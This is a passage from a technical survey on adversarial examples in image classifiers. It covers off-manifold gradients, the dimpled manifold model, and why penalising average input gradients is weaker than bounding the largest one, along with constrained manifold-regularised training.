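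At a point $x_0$ in $P$, the normal gradient is the sum of $a_iw_i$ over the active units, keeping only the normal part of each $w_i$. If $k$ units are active, each of its $\ell$ coordinates has variance $k/(mD)$, so its expected squared norm is $k\ell/(mD)$. Melamed and colleagues show that the squared norm is at least half this value with probability at least $1-e^{-\ell/16}$:

$$\|\nabla_N f(x_0)\| \ge \sqrt{\frac{k\ell}{2mD}}.$$

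For MNIST, $D=784$. If we treat the 86 directions that account for 90% of the variance as $P$, then $\ell=698$. With half the units active, the lower bound is about 0.47, and the same paper's matching upper bound is about 0.94.

*Explaining high-dimensional text classifiers* (Melamed and Caruana, 2023) gives a way to judge whether a normal gradient of 0.47 is large. Inputs whose coordinates have size about 1 are typically about $\sqrt D$ apart, which is 28 here. An output that changes by 1 over that distance needs an average slope of only $1/28$, or 0.036. The normal gradient is about 13 times as large.

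### From a large gradient to a changed label

A large gradient at $x_0$ does not prove that a small perturbation changes the label, because units can switch on or off along the way. Melamed and colleagues therefore prove a separate theorem, which requires

$$\ell \ge 32(m-1)\ln(m^2D).$$

To lower a positive output, they add up the normal parts of the weight vectors with negative $a_i$, subtract those with positive $a_i$, and move the input in the resulting direction. Random vectors in many dimensions are nearly at right angles to one another, so this step raises the input to each unit with a negative output weight and lowers the input to each unit with a positive one. For a negative output they move the opposite way. Let $k'$ be the number of active units whose output weight opposes the current decision. With probability at least $1-5(me^{-\ell/16}+D^{-1/2})$, the sign of the output changes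 after a step of length at most

$$8\sqrt2\,|f(x_0)|\,\frac{m}{k'}\sqrt{\frac{D}{\ell}}.$$

The direction does not depend on $x_0$ except for its sign, so one perturbation pattern works for many inputs.

If $\ell/D$ and $k'/m$ stay fixed as $D$ grows, the length of the step is proportional to $|f(x_0)|$, while the norm of a typical input grows like $\sqrt D$. For inputs with moderate outputs, the step therefore becomes tiny relative to the input. However, the theorem is weak at the size of MNIST. With $D=784$ and $\ell=698$, its condition allows at most three hidden units. If one of the three is active and opposes the decision, the step can be as long as $36|f(x_0)|$. For an output of 1, this exceeds the norm of a typical input, which is 28.

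Melamed and colleagues attribute the width condition to their method of proof, and their experiments suggest that the effect is more general. They trained both layers of networks with 100 hidden units on seven points along a diagonal line in the plane. The decision boundary still passed close to the line, so a small step perpendicular to the line changed the predicted class.

### Smaller initial weights and L2 regularisation

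Because the normal gradient is left over from the initial weights, starting with smaller weights reduces it. If the entries of $w_i$ start with standard deviation $\beta$, the norm of the normal gradient is at most $\beta\sqrt{2k\ell/m}$, again with probability at least $1-e^{-\ell/16}$. Choosing $\beta=1/(D\sqrt2)$ instead of the usual $1/\sqrt D$ keeps the norm at or below $1/\sqrt D$, which is 0.036 for MNIST.

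The other remedy is L2 regularisation, which adds $\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i\|w_i\|^2$ to the training loss. With step size $\eta$, each training step multiplies the normal part of every weight vector by $1-\eta\lambda$. The data never push these weights back up, so after $T$ steps the upper bound is

$$(1-\eta\lambda)^T\sqrt{\frac{2k\ell}{mD}}.$$

If $\eta\lambda=0.0001$, about 37,000 steps are enough to bring it below 0.036 for MNIST.

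Melamed and colleagues tested smaller initial weights on a three-layer network, using MNIST images projected onto 32 dimensions. Smaller weights increased the perturbation needed for unrestricted attacks and for attacks at right angles to the data subspace, but hardly changed the perturbation needed for attacks within it. They therefore complement a manifold bound, which limits the gradient along the manifold but not at right angles to it. Penalising the full input gradient reduces both components.

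### How well the flat model fits real data

Real images fit the flat model only roughly. The 698 directions treated as normal for MNIST still contain 10% of the variance, so training does change the weights in those directions. The model also excludes curved manifolds. For example, the points of a circle span the whole plane, so a network trained on them has no direction in which its weights stay fixed. Melamed and colleagues leave curved manifolds as an open problem.

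Random weights appear to make image networks fragile too. Daniely and Mehalel (2026), in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, study untrained convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across a whole image. They prove that, with probability at least 95%, a single gradient step changes the class, and for typical inputs the step's length is of order $\|x\|/\sqrt D$. The theorem assumes smooth units rather than ReLUs and does not show how much of this fragility remains after training.

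But random weights left over from initialization cannot explain every adversarial example. Melamed and Caruana prove that two networks trained on the same data from different initial weights have nearly orthogonal normal gradients. The cosine of the angle between them is of order $1/\sqrt\ell$, about 0.04 for $\ell=698$. A perturbation built from one network's leftover weights should then have little effect on the other network. In practice, many adversarial perturbations transfer between networks. Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel call this the main open problem for their own theory in *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (2021).

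### The dimpled manifold model

Shamir and colleagues describe training in two phases. The decision boundary first moves quickly to lie close to the entire image manifold, then slowly develops shallow dimples that take it just below the examples of one class and just above those of the other. Shallow dimples are enough to separate the classes if the function is steep in the normal directions. An attack can then cross the boundary with a short step straight off the manifold. This would explain why adversarial perturbations are small and look like noise instead of the target class.

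They could observe both phases directly in two and three dimensions. For a ResNet-50, a common image network, they measured the average distance from CIFAR-10 test images to the decision boundary. This distance fell during the first few passes through the data, then fluctuated without falling further.

Khoury and Hadfield-Menell also place adversarial examples off the manifold, but their argument does not depend on the training process. A classifier can label every point of $M$ correctly and still misclassify points close to $M$. This can happen in as many directions as the codimension, $D-d$, which is large for images.

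Shamir and colleagues estimated the manifold with an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a few numbers and then reconstructs it. They then restricted attacks to either the estimated tangent directions or the estimated normal ones. Attacks along the normal directions had to move an image 1–3% farther than unrestricted attacks did, while attacks along the tangent directions had to move it several times as far.

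Some of that gap is due to the number of directions alone. If a gradient were spread evenly over all $D$ directions, a tangent attack would need about $\sqrt{D/d}$ times the unrestricted distance. The table compares this ratio with the measured one.

| Dataset | Estimated $d$ | $D$ | Tangent attack, measured | Expected from dimension alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 16 | 784 | 364% | 700% |
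| CIFAR-10 | 128 | 3,072 | 623% | 490% |
| ImageNet | 3,584 | 150,528 | 570% | 648% |

CIFAR-10 is the only dataset where the gap is larger than expected from the dimensions. These results support Khoury and Hadfield-Menell's point about codimension more clearly than the claim that training makes normal directions especially steep. The tangent directions are also uncertain, since the CIFAR-10 reconstructions differed from the original images by an average distance of 7.88, about 26 times the length of a normal attack.

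### Adversarial examples on the manifold

Tangent attacks need longer perturbations, but they do succeed. According to Shamir and colleagues, Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2019) also found that ordinary attacks leave the manifold, and they regard on-manifold adversarial examples as generalisation errors. Such an example is a realistic input that the classifier gets wrong, like an ordinary test error. On this view, a classifier that generalises better should have fewer of them, but it could still be vulnerable to perturbations normal to the manifold.

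Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) show in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* that a model with a low error rate can still have errors close to most inputs. For a simple high-dimensional dataset, they prove an upper bound on the average distance to the nearest error. The bound depends on the error rate but not on the model. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell describe the dataset as two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions. On a unit sphere in that space, errors are farthest from the other points when they form a single cap. A cap covering 0.1% of the sphere is about 0.14 from a typical point, while two typical points are about 1.41 apart.

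This effect is much weaker on low-dimensional manifolds. Pope and colleagues' highest estimate of CIFAR-10's intrinsic dimension was 26. On a sphere of that dimension, the same cap would be about 0.6 from a typical point. The margin certificate can rule out nearby errors of this kind.

### Tests from 2026

*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* argues that leaving the manifold cannot fully explain adversarial examples, because some lie on the manifold. It considers all inputs that a network assigns to a class with at least 90% confidence, and measures their spread with the participation ratio, which roughly counts the directions in which a sample varies substantially. For a standard CIFAR-10 network, the ratio was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072, compared with about 10 for natural images of one class. Across 18 networks, the ratio fell as robust accuracy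 rose, reaching about 250 for the most robust ones.

So these class regions extend far in directions where natural images barely vary, as the off-manifold account predicts. However, the evidence is only a correlation. The samples also came from a search that started at random noise, so they describe the class regions as a whole, not specifically the area around real images.

In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) searched for the shortest perturbation that changes the class of each of 100 CIFAR-10 test images, then for the shortest one at right angles to it, and so on up to 50 directions. The distance to the decision boundary grew slowly and smoothly as they added directions. It also stayed short along most of the random combinations of these directions that they tried.

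They did not separate tangent from normal directions, but counting dimensions gives some information. If $d=26$, at least 24 dimensions of any 50-dimensional subspace must be normal to the manifold, so the nearby boundary is unlikely to be only a tangent effect. However, the estimates vary enough that the true dimension may be 50 or more, in which case this argument fails.

Paiton and colleagues' results on adversarial training, which trains a network on attacked images, only partly fit the dimpled manifold model. Shamir and colleagues expect adversarial training to deepen the dimples, which should move the boundary away from the images but also make it turn more sharply. Paiton and colleagues found that the boundary did move away but became flatter, both near the images and at the points they measured between pairs of test images.

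### When a manifold bound is enough

A manifold bound is enough when inputs cannot leave the manifold, as with Murari and colleagues' covariance matrices. A robot's software might also store a joint angle $t$ as the pair $(\cos t,\sin t)$, which lies on the unit circle. If the software computes the pair from one measured angle, any measurement error moves the pair along the circle and the bound applies. If two sensors measure the coordinates separately, their errors can push the pair off the circle, but dividing the pair by its length puts it back.

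The same idea extends a bound to a tube around any manifold whose nearest-point map $\pi$ we know. The function $f(\pi(x))$ has the same values as $f$ on $M$ and doesn't change when the input moves straight off the surface. At a distance $s<\tau$ from $M$, its gradient has norm at most

$$\frac{\tau}{\tau-s}\,L.$$

Covering a tube of radius $\tau/2$ therefore at most doubles the gradient bound. Nobody knows the projection $\pi$ for images, although Melamed and colleagues list several experimental defences that use learned models to project inputs onto the data manifold.

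Without the nearest-point map, covering the tube can require far more data. A common approach is to train the classifier to be correct within a ball of radius $\epsilon$ around each training point. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell prove that in some simple settings this approach needs much more data than other algorithms if training guarantees correctness only inside the balls.

We can see why on a flat manifold. A ball of radius $\epsilon$ centred on $M$ covers a point at height $h$ above $M$ only if the point directly below it is within $\sqrt{\epsilon^2-h^2}$ of the ball's centre. Covering $M$ itself therefore requires a training point within $\epsilon$ of every point of $M$, while covering heights up to $0.9\epsilon$ requires one within $0.44\epsilon$. The number of training points grows as the spacing to the power $-d$, so for $d=20$, covering heights up to $0.9\epsilon$ takes about 16 million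 times as many training points as covering $M$ alone.

Nearest-neighbour classification, which gives each input the label of the closest training point, avoids this problem. On a flat manifold, a normal step of length $h$ adds $h^2$ to the squared distance from every training point, so the closest training point and the label stay the same.

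## Penalising the average gradient and bounding the largest one

Training can limit a function's gradient with a penalty or with a constraint. A penalty adds the mean squared gradient to the loss. If $\ell$ is the loss on one example and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the data, the penalised problem is

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(f_\theta(x),y)\big]+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[\|\nabla_M f_\theta(x)\|^2\big],$$

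where the positive number $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty. A constraint instead requires the largest gradient to stay within $L$:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(f_\theta(x),y)\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \|\nabla_M f_\theta(x)\|\le L\ \text{ for every } x \text{ in } M.$$

However large $\lambda$ is, the penalty limits only the mean squared gradient. Suppose that $f$ minimises the sum of the average loss and the penalty, and has a mean squared gradient of $c$. No function with a mean squared gradient of at most $c$ can have a lower average loss, because its sum would then be lower than that of $f$. Choosing $\lambda$ therefore amounts to choosing an upper limit on the mean squared gradient.

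The constraint also does not restrict slopes below $L$, whereas the penalty increases with every slope, including those needed to fit the data.

### On a curve, a small average is enough

Suppose that $M$ is a curve, and let $E=\int f'(s)^2\,ds$ be the energy of $f$, with $s$ the distance along the curve. For uniformly distributed data, the energy is the mean squared gradient times the length of the curve. If $p$ and $q$ are a distance $t$ apart along it, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

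$$|f(q)-f(p)|\le\int_p^q|f'(s)|\,ds\le\sqrt{t}\,\left(\int_p^q f'(s)^2\,ds\right)^{1/2}\le\sqrt{tE}.$$

The slope can still be very large at some points, but only over a stretch too short for the output to change much. For example, the earlier function has slope 10 on 1% of the unit circle, so it can change by at most 0.63 there.

The decision therefore cannot change within a distance of $f(x)^2/E$ from $x$, even without a bound on the largest slope. With a margin of $|f(x)| = 0.6$ and an energy of $E = 1$, the certified radius is 0.36.

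### The logarithmic bump

The argument fails in two dimensions because the energy is the integral of $\|\nabla_M f\|^2$ over an area. A path has no area, so the gradient can be very large along one path and add almost nothing to the energy.

A bump that falls off logarithmically shows how far this can go. Let $r$ be the distance from its centre, and choose an inner radius $a$ and an outer radius $R$:

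$$b(r)=\begin{cases}1 & r\le a\\[2pt] \dfrac{\ln(R/r)}{\ln(R/a)} & a<r<R\\[6pt] 0 & r\ge R.\end{cases}$$

Between the two radii the slope has size $1/(r\ln(R/a))$, so the energy is

$$\int_a^R\frac{1}{r^2\ln^2(R/a)}\,2\pi r\,dr=\frac{2\pi}{\ln(R/a)}.$$

With $a=10^{-6}$ and $R=1$, the logarithm is about 13.8, so the energy is about 0.45 and the slope at the inner edge is about 72,000. The table compares bumps of outer radius 1 with a cone of the same height and radius, which has slope 1 throughout.

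| Function | Energy | Steepest slope |
|---|---|---|
| Cone | 3.14 | 1 |
| Bump, $a=10^{-2}$ | 1.36 | 22 |
| Bump, $a=10^{-6}$ | 0.45 | 72,000 |
| Bump, $a=10^{-12}$ | 0.23 | 36 billion |

The penalty is lowest for the steepest function and highest for the cone. Bounding the largest gradient would reverse this order. Sampling is unlikely to reveal the problem, since the slope of the bump with $a=10^{-6}$ exceeds 1,000 on only about five billionths of the disc.

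The energy and the margin together don't give a certified radius either. The energy depends only on the ratio $R/a$, so a bump $b$ with outer radius 0.001 and inner radius $10^{-9}$ also has an energy of 0.45. The classifier $0.5-b$ has a margin of 0.5 just outside this bump, but the other class is less than 0.001 away. If the gradient were bounded by $L$, the other class would be at least $0.5/L$ away.

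In three or more dimensions, a narrow cone has little energy despite its steep slope. A cone of height 1 and radius $\epsilon$ has slope $1/\epsilon$ on a ball of volume $V_d\,\epsilon^d$, where $V_d$ is the volume of the unit ball, so its energy is $V_d\,\epsilon^{d-2}$. For $d=20$, within the range that Pope and colleagues estimated for CIFAR-10, halving the radius doubles the slope but divides the energy by about 262,000.

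Penalising a higher power of the gradient helps only if the power is high enough. For the cone, the integral of $\|\nabla_M f\|^p$ is $V_d\,\epsilon^{d-p}$. As $\epsilon$ shrinks, this integral goes to zero when $p<d$ and grows without limit when $p>d$, so for $d=20$ the power would have to exceed 20. As $p$ grows, the $p$-th root of the average approaches the largest gradient, which the constraint bounds.

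### Few labels and unlimited unlabelled data

This weakness of the squared penalty appeared first in semi-supervised learning, where only some of the examples have labels. Manifold regularisation uses the unlabelled examples to estimate the manifold gradient and penalises its mean square. Slepčev and Thorpe (2017), in *Analysis of $p$-Laplacian Regularization in Semi-Supervised Learning*, credit Zhu, Ghahramani and Lafferty with a version that does this on a graph. It joins nearby data points $i$ and $j$ with a weight $W_{ij}$ that falls with their distance. It then chooses values $y_i$ that match the known labels and minimise

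$$\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i,j}W_{ij}(y_i-y_j)^2.$$

A large difference between neighbours corresponds to a steep slope, so the sum approximates an energy.

Nadler, Srebro and Zhou (2009), in *Semi-Supervised Learning with the Graph Laplacian*, studied the limit in which the number of labels stays fixed and the number of unlabelled points grows to infinity. If the graph's connection distance shrinks slowly enough, the rescaled sum approaches $\int\|\nabla y\|^2\rho^2\,dx$, where $\rho$ is the density of the data. In one dimension the minimiser is sensible, since it interpolates linearly between labels where the density is uniform and can change abruptly across a gap with few data.

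Nadler and colleagues prove that in two or more dimensions, functions matching every label can have energies arbitrarily close to zero while being almost constant away from the labelled points, so the method learns nothing in the limit. Their proof uses spikes at the labelled points, shaped like a narrow cone for $d>2$ and a logarithmic function much like the bump above for $d=2$. Replacing the exact label constraints with a loss on the labelled points doesn't help, since the spikes fit the labels perfectly. The analysis is for data that fill a region of $d$-dimensional space, but the same spikes can be placed inside a small patch of a $d$-dimensional manifold.

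Random walks offer another explanation. For labels of $+1$ and $-1$, the value at an unlabelled point depends on the probability that a random walk on the graph, starting there, reaches a positive label before a negative one. As the number of unlabelled points grows, the walk wanders over the whole graph before it reaches a label, so this probability becomes nearly the same from every starting point.

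Nadler and colleagues saw the effect with 3,000 points, only four of them labelled, from two overlapping clusters in the plane. Almost all the predicted values were close to zero, and classifying by sign gave an error of 45%. A better threshold would have separated the clusters reasonably well, so the predictions still contained information about the classes. But the margin, which any robustness certificate needs, had almost disappeared.

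Later work confirmed that the power of the gradient matters. El Alaoui, Cheng and colleagues (2016) showed in *Asymptotic behavior of $\ell_p$-based Laplacian regularization in semi-supervised learning* that the problem degenerates whenever $p\le d$. According to *Properly-weighted graph Laplacian for semi-supervised learning* (2018), these models are well posed with finitely many labels and infinitely many unlabelled points exactly when $p>d$, including $p=\infty$. Slepčev and Thorpe add that spikes can still form for $p>d$ if the connection distance shrinks too slowly.

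Adding labels also solves the problem. *Rates of Convergence for Laplacian Semi-Supervised Learning with Low Labeling Rates* (2020) shows that the squared penalty works if the share of labelled points is much larger than the square of the connection distance. A random walk then reaches a labelled point before it has gone far.

In ordinary supervised learning every training example has a label, so this kind of collapse is not the main concern. But a penalty on the mean squared gradient still does little to prevent narrow errors. If one training image has the wrong label, a flexible function can fit it with a spike that adds almost nothing to the penalty. Under a gradient bound, fitting the same label would require a wide region of wrong outputs, which would increase the error on correctly labelled neighbours. These results concern the best function in a very large class, so they don't establish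 whether gradient descent on a particular network finds such spikes.

### Gradient penalties for neural networks

Penalties on a network's input gradient go back to the early 1990s. *Scaleable Input Gradient Regularization for Adversarial Robustness* (Finlay and Oberman, 2019) traces them to Drucker and LeCun's double backpropagation, which differentiates twice. The first pass finds the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, and the second differentiates the size of that gradient with respect to the weights, so that training can reduce it.

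Gradient penalties became common through generative adversarial networks (GANs), which train a generator to produce artificial samples against a second network. In a Wasserstein GAN, the second network, called the critic, scores each sample. The distance between the real and generated distributions is the largest difference in average score that any critic with an ambient Lipschitz constant of at most 1 can produce between them.

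Gulrajani, Ahmed and colleagues (2017), in *Improved Training of Wasserstein GANs*, consider the equivalent condition, a gradient norm of at most 1 everywhere, intractable to enforce. They instead penalise $(\|\nabla D(x)\|-1)^2$ for the critic $D$ at random points on straight lines between real and generated samples. The penalty therefore acts only along those lines, which may leave the data manifold, and it pushes norms below 1 up as well as norms above 1 down. Terjék (2019), in *Adversarial Lipschitz Regularization*, describes a one-sided version by Petzka and colleagues that penalises only norms above 1.

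Even a one-sided penalty on the exact Lipschitz constant would not meet the target. Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Efficient and Unbiased Implementation of Lipschitz Continuity in GANs*, show this with a short calculation. If the distance between the two distributions is $W$, a critic with Lipschitz constant $k$ can achieve a score gap of $kW$. Training with a penalty of weight $\rho$ then maximises

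$$kW-\frac{\rho}{2}(k-1)^2,$$

and the best choice is $k=1+W/\rho$. With $W=\rho$, the constant is twice the target. Near $k=1$ the penalty is almost flat, so a small violation costs less than it gains. Zhou and colleagues propose penalising only the largest gradient in each batch and, where the limit must hold strictly, adding a multiplier that training adjusts until it does.

*Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (Khan, Gehring and Paaßen, 2026) measured how often a penalty fails to enforce the limit. They paired each training image with a noisy copy and penalised the network if the distance between its two outputs exceeded 0.032 times the distance between the inputs. The table gives the share of pairs that still broke the limit after training, with accuracy on unaltered images in brackets.

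| Penalty weight | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 87% (98.5%) | 100% (78.1%) |
| 10 | 25% (98.3%) | 95% (75.5%) |
| 100 | 4% (98.1%) | 40% (67.0%) |

A higher weight reduced the violations but never removed them, and on CIFAR-10 it lowered accuracy by 11 points. These violations come from randomly chosen pairs, so the worst pairs could exceed the limit by much more.

Averaging over a network's outputs can also hide sensitivity. *ROAD* (2026), a method for training one-step image generators, uses a critic that gives each image many scores. If two scores have gradients $g$ and $-g$, their average gradient is zero, so a penalty on its norm has no effect however large $g$ is. ROAD instead penalises the average of the squared norms, which prevents this cancellation but is still an average over images.

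### The ImageNet experiments

Despite these weaknesses, a penalty can make a network much harder to attack. The strongest evidence comes from Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024), in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*. They trained a Swin Transformer, a modern image network, on unaltered ImageNet images with the objective

$$0.8\,\ell(x)+1.2\,\frac{\epsilon}{\sigma}\,\|\nabla_x\ell(x)\|_1.$$

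Here $\epsilon=4/255$ is the attack budget and $\sigma=0.225$ accounts for the scaling of the pixel values. The norm adds up the absolute values of the gradient's coordinates. If an attacker can change each pixel value by at most $\epsilon$, the largest possible increase in the loss is, to first order, $\epsilon$ times this norm.

They compared the result with adversarial training, which computed a three-step attack on each training image. Both networks started from the same kind of pretrained model. The robust accuracies below are from AutoAttack, a standard collection of strong attacks.

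| Training | Unaltered images | Budget 1/255 | Budget 2/255 | Budget 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.19% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Gradient penalty | 77.78% | 72.04% | 66.20% | 51.58% |
| Adversarial | 77.20% | 72.46% | 67.38% | 56.12% |

The penalty achieved 92% of the robust accuracy of adversarial training with about 63% of the computation per batch. The pattern was similar in a smaller test on CIFAR-10, where the penalty reached 39.60% robust accuracy and adversarial training reached 42.05% at a budget of 8/255. By 2026, both training methods in the table were well behind the most robust ImageNet classifier in *VanillaBench*, which reaches 64% at the 4/255 budget.

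Unlike the penalty in the manifold problem at the start of this section, this one acts on the ambient gradient, which includes the normal part. The ImageNet results therefore give little evidence about how well a penalty on the manifold gradient alone would work.

The penalty also acts on the gradient of the loss rather than of the class scores. The loss gradient becomes small when the network is very confident in the correct class, even if the scores change quickly. A small loss gradient therefore does not bound the Lipschitz constant in the margin certificate.

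The remaining gap between the penalised network and the adversarially trained one is consistent with the penalty reducing the average gradient without bounding the largest one. On 3,200 validation images, the loss gradient had a mean Euclidean norm of 0.31 in both networks, but the standard deviation was 0.67 with the penalty and 0.44 with adversarial training. These figures imply a mean squared norm of about 0.55 with the penalty and 0.29 with adversarial training, so the penalised network had more images with large gradients.

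The gradient also grew faster in the penalised network as Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues moved from a clean image towards an attacked one. They suggest that the network may have overfitted to the clean images, since training had measured its gradient only there. A short extra round of training, which started from the adversarially trained network and applied the penalty at attacked images instead, gave a robust accuracy of 56.49%. This is slightly above adversarial training alone, but it is hard to credit the penalty with most of the result because the network had already been adversarially trained.

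### Why smooth activations help

Earlier gradient penalties had not matched adversarial training on ImageNet, and Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues attribute much of the gap to the activation function, which each unit applies to its input. ReLU has a corner at zero, while GeLU and SiLU have a similar shape but bend smoothly. To isolate the effect, the researchers trained versions of a ResNet-50 that differed only in this function.

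| Activation | Penalty: unaltered | Penalty: AutoAttack | Adversarial training: AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 16.94% | 6.82% | 31.60% |
| GeLU | 60.34% | 30.00% | 32.64% |
| SiLU | 61.84% | 30.58% | 33.40% |

With ReLU, the penalty ruined accuracy even on unaltered images, so the training itself had failed. This can happen even with a single unit, $f(x)=a\max(0,wx+b)$. Its slope is $aw$ when $wx+b$ is positive and zero when it is negative. Changing $b$ can switch the unit on or off at a data point, which changes the slope there, but the derivative of the slope with respect to $b$ is zero except at the switch. Gradient descent on the penalty therefore cannot account for the switching. With a smooth activation, the slope changes gradually with $b$, so the derivative gives the direction in which to move $b$.

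Smoothness also determines how far a small gradient at one point can protect its neighbours. Suppose that the loss has curvature of at most $C$, so that a step of length $t$ from $x$ raises it by at most $t\|\nabla_x\ell(x)\|+Ct^2/2$. Finlay and Oberman consider an attacker who can take a step of any length but pays a cost of $t^2/(2\delta)$ for it. If $\delta C<1$, maximising the increase minus the cost gives at most

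$$\frac{\delta}{2(1-\delta C)}\,\|\nabla_x\ell(x)\|^2.$$

Averaging over the data shows that the squared penalty limits the average damage from such an attacker. The logarithmic bump is consistent with this because, even with its corners rounded, its curvature would be around $7\times10^{10}$, so the bound would cover only attackers with a tiny $\delta$. For ReLU networks, $C$ is generally infinite, so the bound does not apply.

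Finlay and Oberman nevertheless reported that ReLU networks trained with a gradient penalty were competitive with adversarially trained ones. They replaced the exact gradient with the change in the loss over a short step in the gradient's direction. This step can cross a corner that the gradient at a single point does not reflect, so the failure with ReLU may depend partly on how the penalty measures the slope.

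Too much smoothness can reduce robustness. *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness* (Yu, Su and Zhu, 2026) varied how sharply the activation bends and measured AutoAttack accuracy on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Accuracy was highest when the activation's largest second derivative was between 4 and 10. For the standard SiLU it is 0.5, well below that range. However, the paper ran each setting only once and used adversarial training throughout, so the best range for a gradient penalty could be different.

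### Accuracy under attack is not a certificate

AutoAttack accuracy is the share of images for which a particular set of attacks failed. A perturbation that the attacks missed could still change the class, so this share is an upper limit on the true robust accuracy, while a certificate gives a lower limit.

Evaluations based on attacks have often overstated robustness. Khan and colleagues cite a test in which Croce and Hein ran their AutoAttack on 49 defences. Robust accuracy was lower than the original papers had reported for all but one defence, and more than 10 percentage points lower for 13 of them.

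Gradient penalties can make the gradient uninformative at the points where an attack starts, so Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues relied on more than gradient-based attacks. AutoAttack includes one attack that only queries the network's outputs. They also tried perturbations copied from the adversarially trained network, which were less effective than direct attacks. Doubling the number of steps in most of the attacks raised their success rate by only 0.02 percentage points. Longer runs of the same attacks are therefore unlikely to lower the 51.58% figure much, though a different kind of attack could.

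## Training a network under a manifold gradient bound

Cerviño and colleagues train a network under a gradient constraint without choosing the bound $L$ in advance. They set a limit $\epsilon$ on the average loss (not an attack budget, as in earlier formulas) and look for the smallest squared bound $\rho=L^2$ that a network within this limit can meet:

$$\min_{\theta,\ \rho\ge 0}\ \rho\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(f_\theta(x),y)\big]\le\epsilon,\qquad \|\nabla_M f_\theta(z)\|^2\le\rho\ \text{ for almost every } z \text{ in } M.$$

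The extra variable $\rho$ simplifies the problem by replacing the maximum in the objective with one simple constraint for each point of the manifold. This works because minimising the largest of many numbers is the same as minimising a single number that is at least as large as each of them. One could also fix $L$ and minimise the loss, using the same techniques with small changes.

### From multipliers to a probability distribution

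Each point $z$ of the manifold has its own gradient constraint, so there are infinitely many of them. Each one gets a multiplier $\lambda(z)\ge 0$, and the loss constraint gets a multiplier $\mu\ge 0$. If $p$ is the density of the data on $M$ and $dV$ is the volume element, the Lagrangian is

$$\rho+\mu\Big(\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(f_\theta(x),y)\big]-\epsilon\Big)+\int_M\lambda(z)\Big(\|\nabla_M f_\theta(z)\|^2-\rho\Big)p(z)\,dV(z).$$

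If a network violates a constraint, we can make the Lagrangian arbitrarily large by raising that constraint's multiplier. Choosing the network and $\rho$ to minimise the Lagrangian's worst case over all multipliers is therefore equivalent to solving the original problem. In the dual problem, we choose the multipliers first, to maximise the Lagrangian's minimum over networks and $\rho$.

The terms containing $\rho$ add up to

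$$\rho\left(1-\int_M\lambda(z)\,p(z)\,dV(z)\right).$$

If the integral is greater than 1, increasing $\rho$ lowers the Lagrangian without limit, so such multipliers cannot solve the dual problem. If the integral is less than 1, the best choice is $\rho=0$. Squared gradients are never negative, so increasing $\lambda$ until the integral equals 1 cannot lower the dual value. We can therefore require the integral to be exactly 1, which removes $\rho$ and leaves

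$$\max_{\mu,\lambda\ge0}\ \min_\theta\ \mu\Big(\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(f_\theta(x),y)\big]-\epsilon\Big)+\int_M\lambda(z)\,\|\nabla_M f_\theta(z)\|^2\,p(z)\,dV(z).$$

The product $w=\lambda p$ is now a probability distribution over the manifold, and the second term is the average squared gradient under that distribution. An average cannot exceed the largest value, and it equals that value only if all the weight is on the steepest points. For a fixed network, maximising over $\lambda$ therefore makes this term equal to the largest squared gradient.

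Setting $\lambda=1$ everywhere and fixing $\mu$ gives ordinary manifold regularisation with a penalty weight of $1/\mu$. The constrained method instead moves the weight $\lambda$ towards steep regions during training and adjusts $\mu$ until the loss meets its limit.

Reversing the order of minimisation and maximisation doesn't change the optimal value for suitable convex problems, but training a neural network is not one of them. The dual value can therefore be lower than the true minimum, and Cerviño and colleagues bound the difference using their approximation assumption.

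### Replacing gradients with differences between neighbours

Computing a manifold gradient directly requires the tangent directions, which are unknown when the manifold is known only through samples. Green's identity gives a way around this. If $M$ has no edge, or the derivatives of $f$ vanish there, then

$$\int_M\|\nabla_M f\|^2\,w\,dV=\int_M f\,(\Delta_w f)\,w\,dV,\qquad \Delta_w f=-\frac1w\,\mathrm{div}(w\,\nabla_M f).$$

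On a line with constant $w$, the operator $\Delta_w$ is minus the second derivative. For a small step $h$, this is approximately

$$\frac{\big(f(x)-f(x-h)\big)+\big(f(x)-f(x+h)\big)}{h^2},$$

which uses only differences between $f(x)$ and its neighbours. The point-cloud Laplacian does the same with scattered samples $x_1,\dots,x_N$:

$$\mathbf{L}f(z)=\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^N W(z,x_n)\big(f(z)-f(x_n)\big).$$

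The weight $W(z,x_n)$ is proportional to $e^{-\|z-x_n\|^2/4t}$, so it becomes negligible for points much farther apart than $\sqrt t$. It also corrects for regions where the samples are crowded. The distances are Euclidean, but they nearly equal the geodesic distances for close pairs, which are the only pairs that matter.

If all the multipliers are equal, averaging $f(x_i)\,\mathbf{L}f(x_i)$ over the samples gives

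$$\frac1{2N^2}\sum_{i,j}W(x_i,x_j)\big(f(x_i)-f(x_j)\big)^2,$$

which has the same form as the graph penalty used in semi-supervised learning. For example, take three points in a row with outputs 0, 1 and 3, and give each adjacent pair a weight of 1. Multiplying each output by its total difference from its neighbours gives $0\cdot(-1)+1\cdot(1-2)+3\cdot2=5$, which is also the sum of the squared differences, $1^2+2^2$. With unequal multipliers, the definition treats the samples as drawn from $w$, so pairs in heavily weighted regions count for more.

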